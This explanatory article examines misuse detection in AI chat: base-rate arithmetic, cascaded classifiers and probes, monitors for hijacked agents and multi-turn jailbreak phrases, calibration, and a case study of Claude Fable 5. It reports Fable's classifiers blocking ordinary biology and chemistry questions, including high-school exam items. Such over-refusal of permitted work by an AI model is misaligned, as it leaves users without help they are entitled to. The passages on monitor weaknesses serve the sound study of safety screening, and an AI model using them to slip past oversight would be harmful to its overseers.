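# Misuse detection in AI conversations: base rates, false positives and privacy costs

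## How conversations are flagged, and the arithmetic of rare misuse

Misuse detection is the automated screening of AI conversations for signs that someone is using the model to do harm, such as planning violence, running a fraud or getting instructions for a weapon. AI companies screen more conversations than human staff could read. Software flags a small share of them, and then more software or trained employees review the flagged conversations. The companies then ban a few users or, more rarely, report them to the police. Some companies publish totals of these bans and reports.

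A flag is an automated detector's mark on a message, conversation or account as possible misuse, not a confirmed case. Totals of flags and bans are hard to interpret because serious misuse makes up a tiny part of what people ask. When misuse is this rare, a detector can correctly clear nearly every harmless conversation, and most of the people it flags can still be harmless. To interpret a total, readers need to know what the company counted, how often its flags are right, and who checked them before anyone acted. Because of mistaken flags, people who did nothing wrong can lose an account, have a stranger read their messages or, at worst, face a police inquiry.

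### From detector to decision

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about past attacks on courthouses and then about the guards at one courthouse. A week later, in a new conversation, the user asks when that courthouse's judges go home. The user could be a thriller writer, a nervous witness or somebody planning an attack.

Software screens the messages first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools the company uses on ChatGPT: classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers running at once for its model Claude, each a version of Claude set to look for one kind of harm. Each added detector may catch something the others miss, but it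 also makes its own mistakes.

Running a large model over every message takes a lot of computation, so the big developers screen in stages. A lighter check covers every message and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, describes this pattern at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For biological misuse of GPT-5's thinking models, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier that only recognises the topic, then a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the reply. Anthropic first uses a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude has already computed in producing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also starts with a probe, but sets two thresholds for its score. A score below the lower threshold or above the higher one decides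 the case, and only cases in between go to a language model.

Some of these checks stop a reply immediately. Others queue the conversation for review by a trained person. OpenAI's reviewers consider the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated system can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. They may dismiss the flag, escalate it for closer study or decide that the user broke the rules. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, normally has a language model re-examine flagged material. Its employees read the material only when the model's review is unavailable or falls below a set confidence level. Business customers with very sensitive data can apply to have human review turned off, but Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate.

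The right outcome for the thriller writer is no action. For cases where reviewers find a violation, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on sharing or access, and account termination, and users can appeal. Microsoft emails the customer and, except in severe or repeated cases, usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspension. OpenAI investigates a small set of cases further and can report the user to the police, called a referral, if it judges the danger to others imminent and credible.

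Each of the three courthouse questions is innocuous alone, so whether they reach a reviewer depends on how much text the detector processes at once. OpenAI notes that a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, can be worrying even when no single message is. Catching such a pattern requires conversation-level detection, which evaluates all the messages in a conversation, or in several by the same user, together.

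### Messages, conversations, accounts and people

The courthouse user sent three messages in two conversations from one account. If a detector flagged all three messages, the company could truthfully report three flagged messages, two flagged conversations or one flagged account. Ban totals are ambiguous too, because OpenAI says it also bans a banned user's other accounts, so one person can be counted several times in a total of banned accounts. For business customers, the unit can be far larger than a person. Microsoft runs its abuse monitoring on a customer's whole Azure resource, which may be an app with thousands of users. It also offers a separate tool that scores individual users if the customer supplies an identifier for each.

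Error rates also depend on whether the unit is a message, a conversation or a person. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if the monitor fires at any step. Suppose a detector wrongly flags harmless messages at random, at a rate of one in 1,000. A harmless conversation of 20 messages then has a 2% chance of at least one false flag, and a person who sends 1,000 harmless messages in a year has a 63% chance. Real errors are less random. A toxicologist's questions will probably trip the same detector repeatedly, so fewer people receive false flags than the calculation implies, but those people receive more of them.

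### Precision when misuse is rare

Take the conversation as the unit, and suppose that a company handles 10 million of them, of which 1 in 10,000 is misuse. Its detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. Every conversation falls into one of four cells:

| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true flags) | 9,999 (false flags) | 10,899 |
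| Not flagged | 100 (missed misuse) | 9,989,001 (rightly left alone) | 9,989,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The standard measures are ratios between these cells. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all conversations that are misuse: 1,000 out of 10 million. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of misuse that the detector flags: 900 out of 1,000. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags: 9,999 out of 9,999,000. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct: 900 out of 10,899, or 8.3%. About eleven in twelve flags are therefore wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 0.1%. People often confuse the last two measures and take that rate to mean that one flag in a thousand is wrong.

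The general formula follows from the top row of the table. True flags number the total of conversations times the base rate times recall. False flags number the same total times (1 − base rate) times the false-positive rate. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags, and the total cancels:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a detector. With rare misuse, (1 − base rate) is almost 1 and the base rate is almost 0, so the false-positive rate governs the result:

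| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | about 10,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Better recall would barely improve precision. If the detector in the middle row caught every case of misuse, its precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. The number of flags also doesn't reliably show how much misuse there is. All three rows have the same amount of misuse, but the number of flags ranges from about 1,900 to over 100,000. If there were no misuse, the middle detector would still flag 10,000 conversations. A company that knew its detector's error rates could correct the count for them, at least roughly.

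The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. A company cannot look up the real figure, because it does not know how many of the conversations its detector left unflagged were misuse. Test results do not supply the figure either. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a benchmark fixes the share of misuse in its own data, far above the share in real use. On a test set that is half misuse, the detector in the middle row would have a precision of 99.9%.

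Raising the threshold removes false flags but also loses some true ones, so where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a detector gives its highest possible score to 0.5% of harmless conversations, no threshold that flags anything can bring the false-positive rate below 0.5%. This limit is the "saturation floor" described in the benchmark paper.

### Intrusion alarms

The base-rate argument entered detection work through computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered software that searches a network's logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day. He treated ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, and assumed that two of them were intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of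 about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the site's one security officer would face 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, a precision of about 2%. Axelsson wrote that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

That remark implies that low precision causes missed intrusions as well as wasted work. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to rely on, so he used studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its signals are false. Several of the detectors with published test results had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high for the imagined site, though a few of the best came close to the rate it needed. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, proposed rules on waiting times as a compromise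 between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all.

Detectors have improved since 2000, but false alerts can still far outnumber true ones when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would score a random attack above a random harmless run about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of runs and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision, the share of alerts that are true, fell to 0.4%. Precision depended just as much on which harmless runs were in the test, since several detectors fired more often on harmless runs that resembled attacks. A detector's false-positive rate therefore depends on the population it monitors,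 and a rate measured on casual chat may not hold among chemists.

### Data mining for terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the same arithmetic became the subject of a political dispute. A Pentagon programme called Total Information Awareness set out to search records about everyone for signs of terrorist plots, and Congress cut off its funding in 2003. In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, Schneier (2006) imagined such a system checking a trillion events a year, ten of them real plots, and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would raise a billion false alarms for each real plot, or 27 million a day in total. Commenters objected that Schneier had counted fraud per credit card but terrorism per event, which made terrorism look rarer by comparison than it was. The objection to the unit was fair, but counting people instead would still leave very few terrorists among hundreds of millions.

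The fullest statement of the case is *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006), by an IBM engineer and an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It illustrates the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in a thousand. Given to 300 million Americans, the test would find 297,000 of the sick and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. Jonas and Harper argued that screening for terrorists would work less well, because nobody could build a test that accurate. Models of card fraud learn from many thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks are few and each differs from the last.

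Jonas and Harper objected to low precision only in investigations of people. A shop that uses data mining to choose who gets its advertisements is wrong about more than 90% of the recipients, but each error wastes a dollar of postage and a moment of someone's time. Schneier made the same comparison with card fraud, where a false alarm means a phone call. For investigations, Jonas and Harper proposed starting from known suspects and following the links outward, which raises the base rate in the formula before any detector runs.

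In January 2007 the dispute reached the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Harper (2007) warned the committee that false positives would bring law-abiding Americans under investigation for "entirely lawful and innocent behavior". Taipale (2007), who ran a think tank on technology and security, responded at the same hearing in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. Taipale accepted the arithmetic and gave the example of a classifier with 99.9% accuracy that would find 2,997 of 3,000 terrorists along with 299,997 innocent people. But Taipale argued that real systems work in stages, and that a flag at one stage only justifies a somewhat closer look at the next. The objection wrongly assumed a single classifier making a single pass, with serious consequences for everyone it flagged. Taipale also addressed the missing patterns, suggesting that a system could look for more common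 steps toward an attack, such as identity theft or buying weapons.

Taipale conceded that each later stage intrudes further on privacy, and that only more research could establish whether the harms would fall to an acceptable level. But the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in a 2008 report that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", as quoted by The Noisy Channel (2008), a blog. The reasoning about stages applies to any rare target, not just terrorists, and AI companies have since built staged checks into their products. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that sends an exchange flagged by the first check to a stronger classifier instead of refusing the request, which makes many more false positives acceptable at the first check.

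### What a second check adds

A second check can greatly increase precision. The detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 900 true flags and roughly 10,000 false ones. If a second check keeps 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, 855 true flags and about 500 false ones remain. Precision rises from 8.3% to about 63%, while recall falls from 90% to 85.5% because both checks must now flag a conversation.

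*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer defences, gives the general rule in terms of odds. Each check has a likelihood ratio, which is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. The odds that a final flag is right are the initial odds of misuse multiplied by both checks' ratios. Here that is 1/9,999 × 900 × 19, or about 1.7 true flags for each false one.

The multiplication is valid only if the two checks err independently, but the second check is often more likely to flag a harmless conversation if the first one did. Suppose the second check repeats the first one's mistake on a tenth of the false flags and works as before on the rest. About 1,450 false flags then survive, and precision is 37%. If it repeats the mistake on half of them, precision is 14% and most of the benefit is lost.

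One common cause of shared errors is that both checks use models from the same family with different instructions, an arrangement that *Agentic Security* dismisses as "one detector with extra latency". Shared training data can have a similar effect. The conversation itself can also mislead both checks. The thriller writer's questions look like a plotter's to a small classifier, a large one and quite possibly a human reviewer if each sees only the text. A check that draws on different evidence, such as the user's earlier conversations, is more likely to correct the error, but it intrudes more on privacy.

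Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured part of this overlap in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper behind Anthropic's two-stage design. On a set of attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the scores of two separate classifiers correlated more closely than those of a classifier and a probe, even though the probe was trained on much the same data. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. These results cover attacks, but the precision of a cascade depends on whether its checks wrongly flag the same harmless requests.

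In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges that reached it, and those users would have noticed nothing. Harmless requests that the system would have refused made up at most 0.05% of all traffic, but this figure doesn't show what fraction of the refusals were correct.

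Taipale's defence of imprecise flags assumes that a second look imposes little burden, which is nearly true of an automated check. But when a person reads a private conversation that was wrongly flagged, the user has already lost some privacy. In the worked example, reviewers who checked every flag from the first detector would read 9,999 harmless conversations to find 900 cases of misuse. With an independent automated check in between, they would read 500 harmless conversations to find 855 cases. Taipale also told the senators that a match should serve only as grounds for further inquiry and never automatically bring serious consequences. A company that banned users based on the first detector alone would break that rule and, if each conversation came from a different person, would ban about eleven harmless users for every one it caught misusing the model.

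## Detectors tested on chat logs: precision in the test and in use

The worked example used invented error rates. Researchers have measured real ones on public chat logs, notably WildChat, a collection of several hundred thousand ChatGPT conversations. Attacks are more common in their test sets than in actual use, so the precision they report can be many times higher than a company would see.

### A detector of multi-turn attacks

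Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, tested a detector for attempts to talk a model out of its rules over several messages. The detector has to decide almost instantly, so it uses no language model. It searches each user message for phrases typical of these attempts, such as an order to take on a new role, and scores the message from 0 to 1. The total score is the highest message score, plus as much as 0.45 in proportion to the share of messages that matched, plus bonuses for signs such as matches of several kinds. The detector blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7.

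The test set contained 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, and nearly all the harmless ones came from WildChat. The detector caught 534 attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and wrongly flagged 121 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Its precision was therefore 534 out of 655, or 81.5%. Corll took this as evidence that the phrase list was specific enough for production use.

But attacks made up 5.5% of that test set. If both error rates stay the same and only the base rate in the precision formula changes, the results for a million conversations are:

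| Share of conversations that are attacks | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (the test set) | about 50,100 | about 11,400 | 81.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 908 | about 12,000 | 7.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | about 12,000 | 0.75% |

In the last row, the detector flags about 132 harmless conversations for each attack. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also falls, from 85.9% in the test to about 13% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* leaves out F1 and reports recall at a capped false-positive rate.

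All 121 false alarms came from WildChat. They included role-play, fiction with authority figures, and ordinary talk about what AI systems can do. A role-playing game can easily reach the threshold, because four messages that each match a role-changing phrase score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. Corll blamed the phrase list and expected better patterns to remove these errors. But players and attackers use some of the same phrases, so a stricter list would probably also miss some attacks.

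The detector could do worse in real use than in the test. Corll kept only WildChat conversations in which every message was labelled non-toxic, which removed heated or crude exchanges that might have caused more false alarms. Corll assembled 579 of the 588 attacks from sentences in a public set of adversarial prompts, picking sentences that fitted the detector's own categories. The detector caught nothing in two further collections that contained other kinds of attack, and Corll left both out of the results as beyond the detector's scope.

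The test was also too small to show whether a detector is accurate enough for very rare misuse. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 for half the flags to be right. At that rate, Corll's whole set of harmless conversations would produce roughly one false alarm, too few to measure the rate reliably.

### Ordinary and hard harmless cases

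*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, from October 2026, also measured how much precision depends on the mix of harmless cases. In the attacks it studied, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, so the user is the victim rather than the person misusing the model. Its error rates therefore don't apply to chat misuse, but precision is calculated the same way.

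The detector that produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that look like attacks. The 12.2 figure comes from a test in which about a quarter of the harmless runs were hard negatives. With attacks still at 2% of all runs, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. Replacing ordinary runs with hard negatives therefore lowered precision as much as a fall in the base rate from 2% to about 0.6% would have.

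Another detector uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of the harmless runs in one benchmark and 31.3% in another. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 32% on the first benchmark and 5.4% on the second. A buyer who saw only the first result would expect about two false alerts for each true one, but might get seventeen. The study also audited eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. In their mixed test sets, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied this share.

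A third detector, trained on the full text of each run, was almost perfect on one benchmark and no better than chance on the other. It had learned to recognize wording that the first benchmark's generator used for harmless runs but not for hijacked ones. A test that takes attacks from one source and harmless cases from another can inflate any trained detector's score in this way.

Many of the hard cases in detecting chat misuse come from people with professional reasons to ask. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* deals with cyberattacks, where a harmful request can look much like one from somebody defending a network. The Google DeepMind researchers therefore measured false positives separately on ordinary requests, hard ones, multi-turn conversations and long inputs. One existing type of probe wrongly flagged too many long inputs, so they designed others.

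### Errors over a long conversation

Longer conversations give a detector more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags each harmless message with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false flag in n harmless messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1%, a harmless conversation of 50 messages has a 4.9% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. To keep that chance to 0.1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 50,000.

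The language-model monitor in the hijacking study flags a run if it flags any single step, which may explain some of its false alarms. Averaging the message scores would stop false alarms from building up, but Corll proved that under a weighted average, a conversation in which every message is mildly suspicious scores no higher than a single such message. The extra points for repeated matches are meant to fix this. The resulting formula flagged none of 60 test conversations that had one attack phrase among harmless messages, although with so small a sample, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 5%.

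A language model can instead classify the exchange as a whole. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks on the prompt and the reply with one classifier that evaluates the reply in the context of the prompt. It still scores the reply repeatedly while Claude is writing it, so it has many chances to make a mistake. To limit the total, the researchers set the threshold so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, counting all the errors within an exchange as one refusal. In training their probe, they also averaged its scores over neighbouring tokens, the word fragments a model processes, so that one stray high score would not cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

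A threshold set on one collection may not suit another. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested conversation-level detectors with thresholds set to catch 90% of the attacks in a synthetic benchmark. On about 1,000 real conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats, one detector wrongly flagged 11.6%. With a threshold set on a reworded version of the same benchmark, it flagged 20%. Two other detectors flagged none. Conversation-level detection stops errors from adding up message by message, but a badly placed threshold can cause more false flags than this approach prevents.

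### Specialised detectors and general models

A company can buy a specialised detector or ask a general language model whether a prompt is harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared the two approaches in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, sorted into benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. All six general models ranked above the five specialised products. GPT-4 caught about 87% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the benign ones. Two of the products, NeMo and Lakera, wrongly flagged 18.9% and 10.1%. A third, LLM Guard, flagged no benign prompts but caught at most 3.3% of the plainly harmful prompts in any category.

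Even GPT-4's rates would give a precision of only about 0.6% if 1 prompt in 10,000 were harmful. The comparison covered single prompts, not conversations, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The researchers had no access to the detectors that the large AI companies run on their own products.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a different pattern from BELLS on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. Six general models wrongly flagged 33% of benign content on average, and all four dedicated guard models had lower rates. But some guards missed much of the harmful content. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of it. The two studies may disagree because BELLS tested leading commercial systems, while Hu's six general models were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, small by current standards.

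Hu's models also erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, whereas OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. To choose between models, Hu adds up the cost of both errors:

cost = (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate + base rate × miss rate × weight

The weight is the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed case. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-32B, which wrongly flags 19% of harmless items and misses 9% of harmful ones, has the lowest weighted error when half the items are harmful. When 5% or less are harmful, OLMo has the lowest, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, Qwen does better than OLMo only if a miss counts nearly 2,000 times as much as a false alarm, which might be reasonable when the harm is a planned massacre but hardly when it is an insult.

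### Cheap first stages

Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude, according to *Exstill*. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested detectors that need less. In their illustrative figures, a probe uses about 0.1% as much computation as the full model. A detector made by retraining only the model's last layer uses about 4%. On requests about biological weapons, the retrained detector performed slightly better than a separate classifier that uses 25%.

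These detectors can also serve as the first of two stages. Checking a harmless prompt then takes, on average, the first stage's compute plus f times the second's, where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If a probe that uses 0.1% of the full model's compute passes on 5% of them to a second stage as large as the full model, the average is 5.1% of the compute that the second stage would use on each prompt. Misuse is rare, which lowers precision but also keeps the average for all traffic close to this figure.

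In the test, the best first stages cut costs to less than a tenth with little loss of performance. Some two-stage versions did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers thought this was because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first cleared many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

The new detectors' performance against a determined adversary was unknown because nobody in this study attacked them directly. The main score also covered only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, so it cannot show which design is best at around 0.01%, the rate needed for a final decision when misuse is very rare.

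Later cascades passed on a similar share of traffic. The first cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a small language model as its first stage and sent about 10% of traffic to the second. The first stage still accounted for 77% of the cost, and Cunningham and colleagues then turned to probes to save more. Google DeepMind's cascade sent 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error estimates had wide margins.

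### What a confidence score means

Cascades and review queues use a detector's scores as well as its yes-or-no verdicts. A detector is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Hu found that all six general models were overconfident. Applying one correction factor per model, fitted on separate examples, reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

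That correction changes neither the verdicts nor their ranking by confidence. The ranking matters when a company sends only the least certain cases to human review. When Hu set aside the least certain half for reviewers, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all items. OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of the remaining half wrong, because it often assigned high confidence to wrong verdicts.

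In tests reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guard models, but their confidence scores were less reliable. Qwen3Guard made many errors with more than 90% confidence. A company that reviews only low-confidence classifications would miss these errors.

Even a perfectly calibrated score is accurate only at the base rate it was calibrated for. On a test set where half the items are harmful, a score of 90% means the odds that an item is harmful are 9 to 1. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. An employee who sees "90%" beside a flagged conversation could be badly misled unless the company has recalibrated the score for its own traffic.

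### Labels, content and intent

All of these error rates depend on correctly labelling which conversations are misuse. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 prompts that were difficult for a classifier. The new labels matched the original dataset's for only 72% of them. Where several people labelled the same prompt, their agreement had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset.

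Longer definitions can help. For *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote definitions that specify how to label many borderline cases; the one for harassment is over 300 lines long. When three people applied the definition of non-violent crime, they were not unanimous on 30% of conversations, compared with 8% for three leading models. The researchers, who work at Cisco, suggest that people cannot keep so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition.

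On WildChat, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47 of every 1,000 conversations when they used a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.5 of every 1,000 when they used the long definition. Both models could still be wrong where they agree. If a rarer kind of misuse occurred in 1 conversation in 10,000, 1.5 disagreements per 1,000 would be fifteen times the number of real cases, and the company's count would depend heavily on which model did the labelling.

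A single label often covers both what a conversation contains and what the user wants, which causes some of the confusion. Berlin and Swanda separately label harmful content, which is harmful material that appears in the conversation, and harmful intent, which is an attempt to cause or obtain harm. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague shows intent even if the model refuses and no harmful text appears. A user who asks for a summary of a forum thread may receive harassing content without having sought it. A company needs the content label to block harmful replies, but a decision to ban somebody or call the police depends much more on intent.

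Intent is harder to label because it is not in the text. Ferrao and colleagues asked annotators to describe what each user was trying to achieve, then trained classifiers on the descriptions. Their best classifier had the highest average score across five benchmarks of all the systems they compared. But the annotators saw only the prompt, so the classifier learned to predict their guesses about the user's purpose.

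Berlin and Swanda found the same difficulty in a sample of the cases on which leading models still disagreed. In most of them, the models cited different rules, all of which were in the definition. A person could choose between the rules only by relying on a prior view of how suspicious to be of the user.

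## Claude Fable 5: a classifier set to block some harmless requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that screened every request and were stricter on some subjects than others. Almost any question about biology went to a weaker model, regardless of who asked it or why. Anthropic knew that this would affect many people with harmless questions. Most of the wrong flags in biology therefore came from a deliberate policy, and the published figures don't separate them from the classifiers' ordinary mistakes.

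### Fallbacks

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations because of its skill in cyberattacks and biological research. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable adds classifiers. According to Anthropic's launch post, these target cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). When a classifier fired, the user saw a notice and got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

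A fallback disrupts a user less than a ban, and usually less than a refusal, but it can affect more than one reply. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. The flagged text is still in the conversation, so it may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files, web search results and everything else the model reads, so a user can trigger a fallback with text that somebody else wrote. Programmers who use Fable through the API, the interface for other software, get no answer to a flagged request unless they have set up a fallback.

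A classifier's mistakes can also cost users money. When Anthropic's classifiers for biology, distillation or AI development block a request before Fable has produced any output, Anthropic still charges for it. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic says its false-positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026, but doesn't give the rates.

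### The safety margin

Anthropic sets a classifier's threshold below the point where harm begins, so the classifier also blocks some requests that the company considers probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin". The margin helps catch harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its classifiers, because a minor jailbreak may unlock only requests within the margin. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

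For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorted requests into four classes when Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
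| Low-risk dual use | Listing a network's public services, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes in the margin |

A network administrator might ask Fable to list every service that the company's servers expose to the internet. An attacker might start with the same request, but so would anyone who wanted to close unneeded openings. The request is low-risk dual use, so it may well fall inside the margin and go to Opus.

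A penetration tester, whom a client pays to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, would also get a fallback. Anthropic would not count this as a false positive, because it defines the term as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and penetration testing is in scope. The classifier would have identified the content correctly even though the tester meant no harm, which is the distinction between content and intent that Berlin and Swanda drew. A false-positive rate based on Anthropic's definition would therefore leave out many harmless professionals.

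### Under 5% of sessions

Anthropic wrote at launch that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. The launch post gives no rate per request and no estimate of how many fallbacks were mistakes. The rate per request depends on how long sessions are. If requests triggered fallbacks independently and 5% of sessions had at least one, the rate would be about 1% for sessions of five requests, 0.26% for sessions of 20 and 0.05% for sessions of 100. In practice, fallbacks cluster among people who work on biology or security, which makes the conversion even less certain.

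Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions covered fallbacks of every kind. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* misreported it as the rate for a greeting.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers flagged much less. The first Constitutional Classifiers, described in 2025, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and their 2026 successor flagged 0.05%. Neither figure is a share of sessions, so they aren't directly comparable with Fable's 5%. The earlier systems also targeted a narrow set of questions about weapons, whereas Fable's covered most of biology and chemistry and much of computer security, so a higher rate for Fable would not mean that the technology had become less accurate.

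### Tests by users and evaluators

An average over all sessions says little about a biology student's experience. An unsigned test of the early classifier, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable and to Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them. Fable's classifiers blocked 43, or 36%:

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
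| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. School biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, which the tester thought notable, but with 15 questions each, the gap could easily be chance. The 36% figure also depends on the tester's choice of subjects, half of which were in the life sciences or chemistry. The school biology result is much more reliable, and Anthropic's policy of blocking nearly all biology would produce it.

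Professional evaluators could not always tell which model they were testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable fell back to another model on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates differ mainly because the tests contain different amounts of science and security. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to test the model because Anthropic required all Fable traffic to be stored for 30 days.

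Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable's overall score from Vals AI, but it greatly lowered the score on one benchmark. The overall score was 75.14% when Opus answered the refused questions and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. Opus must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of all the GPQA Diamond questions in Fable's place.

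### A safeguard that users could not see

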